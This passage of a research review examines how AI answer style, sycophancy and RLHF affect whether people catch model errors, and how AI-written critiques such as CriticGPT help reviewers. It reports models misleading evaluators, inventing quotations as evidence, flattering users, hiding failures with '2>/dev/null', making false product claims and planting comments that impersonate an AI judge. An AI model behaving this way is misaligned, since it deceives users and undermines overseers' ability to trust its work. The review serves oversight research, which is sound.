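| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found errors about twice as often in assertive answers as in cautious ones, but crowdworkers flagged assertive answers less than a third as often. Even if every flag was right, the crowdworkers missed at least 43% of the faulty answers in the cautious tone, 79% with no instruction, and 91% in the assertive tone.

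These miss rates are rough because the researchers checked only about 50 to 60 answers in each tone. The miss rate for cautious answers could plausibly be from close to zero to about 70%. The rate for assertive answers is more certain, and would still be around 85% if the true error rate were at the low end of the plausible range.

The instructions also changed more than the tone, since cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The crowdworkers therefore weren't judging the same errors in different tones. Based on their pay, they probably spent only about three minutes on each pair of answers. The researchers also acknowledge that their own verdicts weren't strictly unbiased.

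Complex language didn't have the same effect as assertive language. When the models used long words and technical terms, crowdworkers flagged 4.4% of answers and the researchers flagged 18.6%. The gap was slightly wider for answers in simple language, where crowdworkers flagged 5.1% and the researchers 25.0%.

Raters may let their overall impression of an answer influence their judgment of its facts. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer to a different request. The crowdworkers correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but also marked them as less factual, even though whether an answer is factual doesn't depend on the question. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) describes evaluators who also confused correctness with relevance and consistency, and who relied more on surface cues as the tasks became denser.

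In Hosking and colleagues' study, answers that seemed more assertive also got higher ratings for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68. Better answers may sound more assertive, so this doesn't show that tone caused the higher ratings. The cautious answers got the lowest ratings, even though the researchers found the fewest factual errors in them. However, crowdworkers marked 24% of the cautious answers as refusals of a reasonable request, and refusals lowered ratings more than any other fault.

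Specialists may be harder to fool. In Xu and colleagues' dermatology study, physicians resisted wrong advice better than lay people did, but the study tested explanations, not tone. A direct test would show specialists the same error in cautious and assertive versions of the same answer.

### Does "I'm not sure" reduce misses?

An uncertain tone might expose errors that an assertive one would hide, or it might just make people reject more answers, including correct ones. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence for telling these effects apart in *I'm Not Sure, But*. They gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong on half the questions, and everyone could look things up.

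One group saw a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but", in half of the AI's answers. Another group saw an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but", in half of the answers. The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong.

| Group | Wording of the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
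| No hedges | Plain | 67% | 12% |
| First-person hedges | Plain | 56% | 8% |
| First-person hedges | Hedged | 48% | 11% |
| Impersonal hedges | Plain | 67% | 5% |
| Impersonal hedges | Hedged | 52% | 17% |

Impersonal hedges mostly reduced trust in right and wrong answers alike. When people saw a hedge, they accepted fewer wrong answers but also rejected about three times as many right ones. These rates imply that sensitivity (*d′*) fell from about 1.2 to 0.9.

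First-person hedges worked better. The implied *d′* in that group was about 1.3 for both hedged and plain answers, compared with 0.8 in the group that saw no hedges. Seeing some hedges may therefore have made people check all answers more carefully, while each hedge mainly made them more willing to reject the answer it appeared in. Participants in this group also reported doing their own web searches for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of plain ones.

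Overall accuracy was 73% with first-person hedges and 64% without hedges, a significant difference. Accuracy with impersonal hedges was 68%, not significantly higher than without hedges. The breakdown in the table comes from an exploratory analysis with wide margins of error, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result.

Hedging didn't remove the harm from wrong answers. On questions the AI got wrong, people without AI answered correctly 65% of the time, compared with 52% for people who saw a first-person hedge. People who saw the hedge were also less willing to use the system in future, which gives companies a reason to avoid such wording.

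A hedge should be more useful if it appears mainly when the model is likely to be wrong. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested this by varying the confidence and length of AI answers. In this experiment, 179 participants each saw answers to 40 multiple-choice or trivia questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The answers began with a phrase such as "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure".

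People rated an answer as much less likely to be correct when the AI sounded unsure. The researchers then kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, meaning the probability the model assigned to its answer. In this subset, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones than people who saw the models' default explanations. But this was a reanalysis of existing responses, and participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve.

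Models also have to express their uncertainty accurately, but *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that they systematically fail to. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested what happens when people see a model's actual uncertainty estimates. Their 192 participants, all graduates without medical jobs, answered medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, which was wrong on half of them. The interface showed either no uncertainty score, one for the whole answer, one for each reasoning step, or one for each word.

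None of the displays improved accuracy. Participants accepted about 52% of the wrong answers without a display and between 52% and 57% with one. Those who saw a score for each reasoning step opened the linked sources on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for those who saw no scores. They may have relied on the scores instead of checking, whereas the first-person hedges seemed to prompt people to check.

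### Length

Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the AI's explanations in the same experiment. Long explanations typically had between 64 and 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. Some answers came with no explanation, only a statement of how sure the AI was. People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and more confident still when the explanations were long.

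Longer explanations didn't help participants spot wrong answers. Steyvers and colleagues measured this with AUC, the chance that a person rates a random right answer as more likely to be correct than a random wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5. Participants averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, which the researchers interpret as no real difference. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, so it contained much better information about likely errors than the explanations conveyed.

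Longer explanations made people more willing to accept answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (in signal detection terms, their criterion shifted but their sensitivity didn't improve). Someone who rejects every answer that seems less than 60% likely to be right would reject fewer answers when the explanations are long, and so would miss more errors but also reject fewer correct answers.

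These participants had little knowledge of their own. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions. A specialist might use a longer explanation to find a mistake. The models were also old, and the newest was GPT-4o mini.

In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals from fields such as finance and healthcare to check answers that a newer model, GPT-5, gave to reasoning problems. Seven of the 15 answers contained a planted error.

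| Length of the wrong answer | Estimated miss rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 75% | 58% to 87% |
| Medium | 46% | 29% to 64% |
| Long | 69% | 51% to 83% |

These results don't establish that medium-length answers are safest. Only seven wrong answers were divided among three lengths, so each estimate depends on a few problems, and the medium-length answers may have contained more obvious errors. Even the longest answer had only 150 words. The researchers planted each error by changing the conclusion and leaving the reasoning intact, so a careful reader could find it by noticing the contradiction. The study therefore provides little evidence of how well people detect a subtle error in the middle of a long argument.

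The evidence that length raises ratings is stronger. Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers preferred longer answers up to the point where they became repetitive, and participants in the Stack Overflow study sometimes preferred ChatGPT's wordy answers to the human ones. But the crowdworkers also flagged factual errors more often in both the shortest and the longest answers, so length didn't simply make them less alert to errors.

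People may also have good reasons to favour longer answers. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), models that wrote longer answers tended to get more legal questions completely right, with a correlation of about 0.7. The extra words probably weren't the cause, since GPT-5.5 had the second-best score with some of the shortest answers, at about 990 words, and the experts' reference answers averaged only 536. Much of the models' extra length was background and structure that the questions didn't need.

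By contrast, *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that, within a single model, wrong answers tended to be longer than right ones, and that length alone often predicted errors as well as more sophisticated methods did. If both patterns hold more widely, someone choosing between models might reasonably trust the one that writes more, but should be more suspicious of its longest answers.

Length can also make an answer easier to check. GPT-5.6 Sol's slip with the reciprocals is visible because the model wrote out its working. If it had given only the total, a reviewer would have had to redo the whole calculation. But extra detail helps only if it covers the step that could be wrong, and the long AI-written proofs in First Proof often didn't cover that step.

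*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) describes research suggesting that access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but that citations can also increase trust even when they offer weak support.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is when a model seeks approval in unwanted ways, such as by agreeing with a user's mistake. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined whether people reward this behaviour. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset of human preferences and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was friendlier or more truthful. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer people had preferred. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and people also favoured truthful answers.

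The researchers then tested whether people could recognise a convincing falsehood. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as that eating carrots improves night vision. For each one, a model wrote a reply that agreed with it and another that corrected it and explained why. To make the agreeing reply as persuasive as possible, they generated 4,096 versions and used a reward model to pick the best. Crowdworkers without internet access then chose the reply they preferred.

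The crowdworkers usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The reward model Anthropic used to train Claude 2 made similar mistakes, preferring the agreeing reply to a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction with an explanation, but for the hardest misconceptions it still chose the agreeing reply 45% of the time.

This experiment shows that persuasive writing can lead people to accept a falsehood when they can't look it up. It doesn't show that people miss more errors when an answer agrees with them, because the crowdworkers were judging replies to somebody else's misconception. A person who already believes that carrots improve night vision may well be easier to fool. The researchers also acknowledge that some of the misconceptions may be true. Carrots, for example, do help people whose night vision is poor because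 they lack vitamin A.

More recent work suggests that agreeing with users modestly raises ratings. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined three sets of preference data and found that the preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common. The largest differences often appeared where agreement was appropriate, and an answer that agrees with a correct user should get a higher rating. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes experiments in which users rated sycophantic answers higher in quality and judged the models that gave them to be less biased. People were also more certain of their views after talking to agreeable models, which could make them less likely to look for errors.

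### Adjusting public rankings for style

Several public rankings of AI models rely on votes, so a model could climb them by writing in a style that voters like. In Chatbot Arena, now Arena.ai, users compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) explains that the site turns these votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that estimates each competitor's strength from wins and losses. To adjust for style, researchers add the differences in style between the two answers:

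ln[*P*/(1 − *P*)] = *a* − *b* + *g* × *z*

Here, *P* is the probability that model A beats model B, *a* and *b* are the models' strengths, *z* is the difference in length between their answers, and *g* is how much voters favour length. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), for example, calculates *z* by dividing that difference by the answers' combined length. Each additional style feature, such as the number of headings or the amount of bold text, adds another term. The regression estimates the strengths and style effects together, and the adjusted ranking uses only the strengths.

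Suppose that model A usually writes 300 words and model B usually writes 100, but their answers are sometimes equally long. In this invented example, users vote on 1,000 pairs:

| Length of the answers | Pairs | Wins for A | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 300 words, B 100 words (*z* = 0.5) | 800 | 480 | 60% |
| Equal (*z* = 0) | 200 | 90 | 45% |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 570 | 57% |

Without the adjustment, A ranks first by 49 points, on a scale where a 100-point lead means winning 64% of votes. A wins only 45% of votes when the answers are equally long, so with the adjustment *a* − *b* is ln(0.45/0.55), or −0.20. The regression attributes A's extra wins to length, with a *g* of 1.21, and B ranks first by 35 points.

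In practice, adjustments often have smaller effects. *Copilot Arena* (2025) ranks models by programmers' choices between code suggestions. When it adjusted for length and response time, a few models in the middle of the ranking swapped places, but the broad tiers stayed the same.

Voters still seem to favour longer answers. *RSI Arena* (2026) estimated the effect of length in two rounds of voting, using a scale on which Arena.ai's 2024 estimate was 0.25. The estimate was 0.17 in the first round, with a confidence interval that just included zero, and 0.39 in the second, with an interval from 0.24 to 0.56. Arena.ai has shown its style-adjusted ranking by default since May 2025.

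The adjustment treats padding and useful detail the same way. If A's longer answers won because they included a warning that B's left out, the regression would still attribute those wins to length, and A would lose credit for them. The adjustment also can't correct for errors that voters missed, because it doesn't use data on which answers were right. If A's answers sounded convincing but were wrong, and voters didn't notice, A would keep those votes however long its answers were.

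## Does training a model on human approval make its errors harder to see?

It can, at least when the source of the reward can't check the facts. In the best-known experiment on the question, people missed far more of a model's errors after it was trained with RLHF. But the training setup was flawed, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary RLHF has this effect.

### The incentive

Unlike a voter's mistake, which distorts a ranking, a rater's approval of a convincing wrong answer during RLHF helps to shape the next model. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and raters approve 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Its approval rate is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 70%. If the model's accuracy rises to 70%, approval rises to 75%. If its accuracy stays at 60% but raters approve 60% of its wrong answers, approval rises to 78%. Both changes increase the reward, so training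 will favour whichever is easier to find.

More generally, if *q* is the share of right answers, *a* the share of those that raters approve and *m* the miss rate,

approval = *qa* + (1 − *q*)*m*.

If a model answers correctly a fraction *q* of the time, and raters approve a fraction *a* of its correct answers and a fraction *m* of its wrong ones (the miss rate), then an extra point of accuracy raises approval by *a* − *m* points, and an extra point on the miss rate raises it by 1 − *q* points. The worse raters are at telling right from wrong, the less approval a model gains by being right. A model that is right 98% of the time gains little approval from making its errors more convincing, so the incentive to do so should be strongest on tasks that models still often fail.

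The miss rate can also rise without any error becoming more convincing. If a model makes ten obvious errors and ten subtle ones in every 100 answers, and raters miss one obvious error and eight subtle ones, their miss rate is 45%. If training then removes all the obvious errors, the miss rate rises to 80%, though the number of missed errors falls from nine to eight. A fair test therefore has to compare errors on the same questions.

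*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) mathematically analyzes the incentive to hide errors when evaluators see only part of what a model does. In one example, an agent installing software can add `2>/dev/null` to a command to discard its error messages. Training on evaluators' ratings sometimes selects the version that hides failures. If the installation is worth attempting, a heavy enough penalty for suppressed errors makes training select the version that leaves errors visible.

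### Three rewards and two tasks

Wen and colleagues tested whether this happens with real evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2025). They distinguished three rewards:

| Reward | What it measures |
|---|---|
| *R*\* | Whether the output is actually correct |
| *R*<sup>human</sup> | Whether human evaluators judge it to be correct |
| *R*<sup>train</sup> | The score that the model receives during training |

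Training raises the reward the model is trained on. If human evaluators then rate its answers higher but the answers are no more often correct, the model has become better at convincing people without getting better at the task.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with either a reward model built for this task or a general one built from people's votes in Chatbot Arena. In the programming task, a model solved problems from the APPS collection, and an automatic check rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem.

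Thirty-five evaluators, including teachers, writers and editors, had three minutes for each reading question and could see the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. The researchers had dismissed half of the programmers they hired and ten of the 45 readers, for reasons such as careless tests or blind agreement with the model, so those who remained were probably more careful than typical raters. Neither group knew whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

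| Task and training reward | Miss rate before RLHF | Miss rate after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators' overall error rate, which includes false alarms, rose from 31.3% to 45.7% on programs. It reached 58.5%, worse than guessing, on reading questions with the task-specific reward. With the general reward, approval rose by 9.4 percentage points while correctness fell by 1.8.

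Most of the comparison used questions where training didn't change whether the model's answer was right, so the removal of obvious errors can't explain much of the increase. Evaluators didn't put in less effort either. They used the full three minutes on reading questions and spent slightly longer on programs after RLHF (558 seconds against 540). Nine of the ten programmers made more mistakes after RLHF, but with so few people the result was only just significant (p = 0.049).

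Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on *R*\*. Correctness improved, and the miss rate rose much less than it had with *R*<sup>train</sup>, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself. However, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) found that rewarding only correctness produced solutions that people found hard to evaluate in limited time.

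### How the wrong answers got through

On the reading task, the model made up evidence both before and after RLHF, but the evidence it made up before was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. In one example after RLHF, it supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with invented quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. Its arguments also became more consistent after RLHF; earlier, they sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other.

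Evaluators' usual checks worked less well on programs written after RLHF. Wrong programs from before RLHF typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but some from after RLHF passed all three to five tests the evaluator wrote. One of these passed only 26.8% of the tests in APPS, while the earlier model's program, which evaluators had found easier to reject, passed 58.3%. The later programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied more on testing.

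In one problem, a cinema clerk who starts with no cash has to give change to everyone in a queue. The earlier model's program looked up the two previous customers without checking that there were two, and the evaluator easily spotted this. The later model's program was also wrong, but it had no such obvious error and passed all five tests the evaluator wrote.

An automated detector that reads a model's internal activity did no better at identifying wrong code from the RLHF-trained model. It performed little better than chance, although it identified wrong code from a deliberately sabotaged model almost perfectly.

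### Bugs in the training setup

Wen and colleagues described their setup as a standard RLHF pipeline, but in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that the models and the rewards often lacked the information they needed. Others had accepted the original description, including *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that treats the result as a "performance illusion" inherent in such pipelines.

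| Task and training reward | Problem with the reward | Problem with the model's input or output |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | The reward model never saw the passage, either when learning to score answers or when scoring them | The model saw only the start of the passage, which was too little to settle the answer in about 87% of cases |
| Reading, general reward | The reward model didn't see the passage when scoring answers | Same as above |
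| Programming | None identified | The model saw only part of the problem in about a third of cases, and could write only 384 tokens (word fragments) |

On the reading task, the model usually couldn't work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so there was little to reward except arguments that sounded good. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time. They suggest that the output limit in the programming task may have encouraged dense code, which would help explain why evaluators found it hard to read.

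They then corrected one of the three settings, the reading task with the general reward. They gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original setup, it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

This is strong evidence that the original result depends on the setup, but it doesn't show which flaw was responsible. Chandna and colleagues attribute the problem entirely to the missing text. But when they cut the passages again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. So the newer model or the new prompts must also have made a difference. A model could also learn to argue more persuasively while its accuracy stays at chance, and their definition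 of the problem wouldn't cover this.

The rerun didn't include human evaluators, so nobody knows how many of the corrected model's errors people would miss. They could be harder to spot than the original model's, but there would be fewer of them. Even if evaluators accepted every one, they would make up 28% of all answers, compared with about 35% for the errors evaluators missed from the original model after RLHF (half its answers were wrong, and evaluators missed 70% of those).

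### The reply, and what still stands

The version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong on 1 December 2025 includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, but the version published for the ICLR conference does not. They say that the flaws in the reward were deliberate, but that the deception was still unintended because they never prompted the model to deceive people or explicitly rewarded it for doing so. They withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters who don't have time to check a long article. They also argue that popular training software commonly cuts inputs short, and that companies with less computing power than the leading labs may still do this.

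The first part of this defence is partly convincing, because raters do judge answers they can't fully check. But the paper didn't mention these choices, so readers couldn't have known that the "standard" pipeline hid the passage from the reward model. The reply also gives no good reason for hiding most of the passage from the model being trained. Developers who want a model to answer questions about a text would normally let it read the text.

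The experiment therefore no longer supports the claim that ordinary RLHF makes errors harder to see. The miss rates are still valid, because the bugs affected how the models learned, not how people judged their answers. Students who could run the code accepted 30% of wrong programs from the model before RLHF and 48% after it. The reading results still show that training can make wrong answers more convincing when the reward can't detect errors.

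The programming result has held up best, though Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun it. In the LessWrong version, they say they would be somewhat surprised if the bugs accounted for most of the effect. But the reward in that task came from two easy tests, not from people. The result therefore shows that training a model to pass weak tests can also help its wrong programs pass the tests people write, which is a slightly different problem from training on approval. The corrected rerun reversed the result for the general reward model, the one built from ordinary human preferences.

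Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in real products. They distinguish the judgments of paid raters from feedback given by users, who may simply reward what pleases them. Lambert describes one product failure, an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model extremely sycophantic. When a user said they felt like both a god and a prophet, it responded with admiration.

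### Other tests, including stronger models

A separate experiment shows how people can approve of a bad answer until they see its consequences. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained small shopping assistants on ratings from simulated customers. One version learned from ratings given straight after the conversation, and another from ratings given after the customer had found out whether the product met their needs. The researchers then had 200 people shop with one version or the other.

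| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate among buyers | 64% | 23% |

Shoppers were equally happy with both assistants at first, so their immediate ratings didn't reveal that one was misleading them. In *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), largely the same team measured how training on immediate satisfaction changed what an assistant claimed. When the assistant had no information about a feature the customer wanted, it claimed that the product had it 21% of the time before training and 85% afterwards. When its information showed that the feature was missing, the rate of false claims rose from 12% to 68%. The assistant's internal estimates suggested that they hadn't become much less accurate, but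 that the assistant had become less likely to report the facts.

These shoppers couldn't check the claims, so the experiments show that approval training can produce more falsehoods, but not that it makes those falsehoods harder for a careful reviewer to detect. The models were also small, and the approval came from another AI model.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a much stronger model, from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, on mathematics problems. The judge was again an AI, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and its approval served as the reward. It saw each solution but not the correct answer. During training, accuracy first rose from a little under 67% to a peak of about 73%. Accuracy then fell while approval kept rising, and the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

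This is the pattern Wen and colleagues described, and missing text can't explain it. It also suggests that the amount of training matters, because the same reward that improved the model at first later made it worse. Developers with an answer key could stop training at the peak, but they wouldn't need the judge. The problem appeared sooner when the researchers showed the judge two solutions at a time, as RLHF usually does with raters. Adding a second player that argued against each solution delayed the problem.

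Some of the tricks would be unlikely to work on people. The model used authoritative language, described problems as flawed, and inserted comments that impersonated the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained these comments. A human reviewer would presumably notice that a solution included its own verdict.

A better grader reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two AI graders on medical and science questions. The weaker one agreed with a panel of stronger graders on 76% to 82% of judgments, and the better one on 92%. When the weaker grader was used for training, the scores it gave rose sharply, while the panel's scores rose much less and then levelled off. Using the better grader narrowed this gap but didn't close it.

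None of these tests on AI judges measured what people would miss, but some evidence suggests that people and AI judges miss some of the same errors. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, researchers trained a model to get flawed mathematics solutions past a smaller model. As the flaws became harder for the smaller model to detect, people also became less accurate at judging the solutions. Unlike a model trained only for approval, this one was instructed to deceive, but the result suggests that some errors that fool an AI judge will also fool a person.

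## Do AI-written critiques help people find more errors?

AI-written critiques help people find more errors when the AI model that writes them, called the critic, finds errors the reviewer would have missed. Critiques are comments that point to specific flaws in an answer. People who start from a critique tend to keep many of its points and add few of their own, so the result depends heavily on how good the critic is. There is much less evidence that critiques lead people to the right final verdict.

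A critique keeps a reviewer from missing an error only if the critic finds the error, the reviewer accepts the point, and the reviewer's final verdict is right. A critic might point out that `[[]] * 3` creates one inner list instead of three, but the reviewer might not believe it, or might believe it and still approve the code because they think the lists will never change. Most studies measure only one or two of these steps.

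### An early test on summaries

OpenAI researchers tested whether AI-written critiques help people find more errors before ChatGPT's release. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to criticise such summaries. In one example, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that the summary should mention that the setting is a video game.

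Raters then looked for as many flaws as they could in other summaries. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from the model and could adopt any of them with a click. Raters who saw critiques listed about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer. The biggest increase was in minor flaws and missing information, but they also reported more inaccuracies and serious flaws.

A longer list may not contain more real flaws, because raters could have adopted mistaken critiques. To check, the researchers had people write some summaries with a deliberate, subtle flaw. These writers later judged whether raters had found that flaw and whether each criticism was valid.

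| Deliberately misleading summaries | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Raters found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

Raters who were shown AI-written critiques found the planted flaw much more often, though they still missed it more than half the time. Their criticisms were about as reliable as those made without this help, but they made more of them, so the number of invalid criticisms also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

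The model's critiques partly replaced the raters' own work. Raters with help adopted about as many of the model's critiques as raters without help wrote in total, which implies that the assisted raters wrote only about half as many themselves. They may have had less to add once the model's critiques covered the obvious points. The researchers also told everyone to read only as much of the text as they needed, so the model could find things in passages that raters had skipped.

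Raters with help gave the model's own summaries an average of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6 from raters without help. The lower rating could be more accurate, but the study had no correct ratings to compare it with.

### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

Two years later, McAleese and colleagues applied the same idea to code that ChatGPT had written. To train a critic, they needed raters who could tell good critiques from bad ones. This is difficult when nobody knows what is wrong with the code, so they paid contractors to insert bugs into it.

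The researchers illustrate the process with the list mistake from the Python documentation. The original code correctly creates separate lists with `[[] for _ in range(n)]`, and a contractor changes this to `[[]] * n`. The contractor describes the bug as if they had found it in a code review, then runs an existing critic on the code three times. If the critic finds the bug every time, the contractor is supposed to plant a subtler one, although the researchers didn't strictly enforce this.

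The same contractor then ranks several critiques of the altered code, and can easily tell which ones found the bug. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these rankings and used it to train CriticGPT, which is based on GPT-4. This is RLHF, so the critic could in principle learn to write convincing but false critiques. A contractor who knows about the planted bug is unlikely to rank a critique highly if it misses that bug, but could still believe in other bugs the critic made up.

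A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug, and also more likely to include a false one. To control this trade-off, the researchers generated 28 candidate critiques for each program and chose the one with the highest value of

*r* + *λ* × *n*,

where *r* is the reward model's score, *n* is the number of passages that the critique highlights and *λ* is a bonus for each passage. Suppose one critique scores 2.0 and highlights two passages, while another scores 1.5 and highlights five. With a bonus of 0.1, the shorter critique wins by 2.2 to 2.0. With a bonus of 0.3, the longer one wins by 3.0 to 2.6. At the setting the researchers normally used, the chosen critiques highlighted four passages on average.

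CriticGPT's review of a program for the `/safedir` task contains both a good catch and a needless complaint. ChatGPT's program worked out the file's full path first, so `..` no longer defeated the check. But it then checked only whether the path began with `/safedir`, so a file in a folder called `/safedir2` would pass. CriticGPT pointed out that files in similarly named folders could pass the check. It also objected that the function opened files only for reading, although the request didn't mention writing to them.

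### People alone, the critic alone and both together

The human reviewers came from the pool of contractors who helped to train ChatGPT. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about 50 minutes per review. They could run the code and consult reference manuals. They started some reviews with an empty form and others with CriticGPT's comments already filled in, which they could keep, edit or delete. They often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, but added new ones less often.

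Other contractors then compared the critiques without knowing who or what had written them. They judged whether each critique was comprehensive (left out no clear and severe problem) and whether it contained invented problems or nitpicks. The last column below gives their overall preferences on natural bugs.

| Who wrote the critique | Comprehensiveness | Invented problems and nitpicks | Preferred to a critique by an unassisted person |
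|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | Lowest | Fewest | – |
| People with CriticGPT | Higher than people alone, but no higher than CriticGPT | In between | 60.4% of the time |
| CriticGPT alone | Higher than people alone | Most | 62.8% of the time |

People who used CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive critiques than people working alone, mainly because they started with its comments. They covered no more of the serious problems than CriticGPT did alone, but they made fewer false claims. They seem to have contributed mainly by deleting bad comments.

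CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than contractors working alone, and so did ordinary ChatGPT when asked for a critique. McAleese and colleagues read some of the contractors' reviews and concluded that this was mainly because contractors made fewer comments. Some contractors were also unfamiliar with a particular Python library, and some of the bugs were very hard to spot.

The planted bugs were similar to the ones CriticGPT had trained on, which gave it an advantage. People with CriticGPT also wrote more comprehensive critiques than people alone on natural bugs, which is encouraging, but raters had already caught all of those bugs once. The contractors who rated comprehensiveness knew about one bug in each program, and might not have noticed if a critique left out another.

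### Answers that a rater had called flawless

McAleese and colleagues also looked for errors that people had missed. They ran CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a rater had marked as "flawless", most of which didn't involve code. Whenever CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that there was a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of answers that the first had called flawless.

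The two checks used differently selected answers, so these figures don't show that critiques make reviewers four times as likely to notice an error. Contractors who saw critiques reviewed only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, while those who didn't see critiques reviewed "flawless" answers whether or not CriticGPT would have flagged them. If CriticGPT is good at picking out bad answers, the flagged ones will contain more errors whether or not critiques help reviewers find them.

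Suppose, for example, that a second contractor working alone would downgrade 60 of 1,000 "flawless" answers, or 6%, and that CriticGPT flags 200 of the 1,000, including 48 of those 60. A contractor who reviewed only the flagged answers, without seeing the critiques, would still downgrade 48 of them, or 24%. CriticGPT would have helped by selecting which answers to review again, but its comments would have made no difference. The researchers could have separated the two effects by hiding the critiques from some of the contractors who reviewed flagged answers.

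The test also had no ground truth. Some contractors may have believed false criticisms or dismissed valid ones. Still, a critic that can direct people to bad answers is useful even if nobody reads its comments, because companies can't afford to have every answer checked twice.

### Does the final verdict improve?

In the most direct test of whether critiques improve final verdicts, McAleese and colleagues asked contractors to pick the correct one of two competition programs without running them. Showing the contractors an AI-written critique of each program made no significant difference to how often they chose correctly.

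The researchers suspect that the critic was too weak for these problems. They ran ChatGPT many times on each problem to get a correct solution, but used only one critique per program, which came from an early critic without the search through 28 candidates. Another possible reason is that a critic asked to criticise both programs will usually find something to say about both, and an invented bug in one can look as serious as a real bug in the other to someone who can't run the code.

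False critiques can also make verdicts worse. OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes mislabel answers after seeing a bug the critic invented. When it published the research, the company was starting to add similar critics to its process for rating ChatGPT's answers. McAleese and colleagues hadn't tested whether this would produce a better model, because that would have meant paying for full rounds of training with and without critiques. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better training, but acknowledged that critics could introduce consistent biases of their own.

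### When developers start from an AI review

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), a smaller experiment, found no improvement in the number of more serious problems people caught. It analysed 72 code reviews by 29 developers, who had a median of ten years' programming experience. The short programs they reviewed contained 48 planted issues, of which about 14 were functional bugs and the rest were problems such as duplicated code or documentation that didn't match the program.

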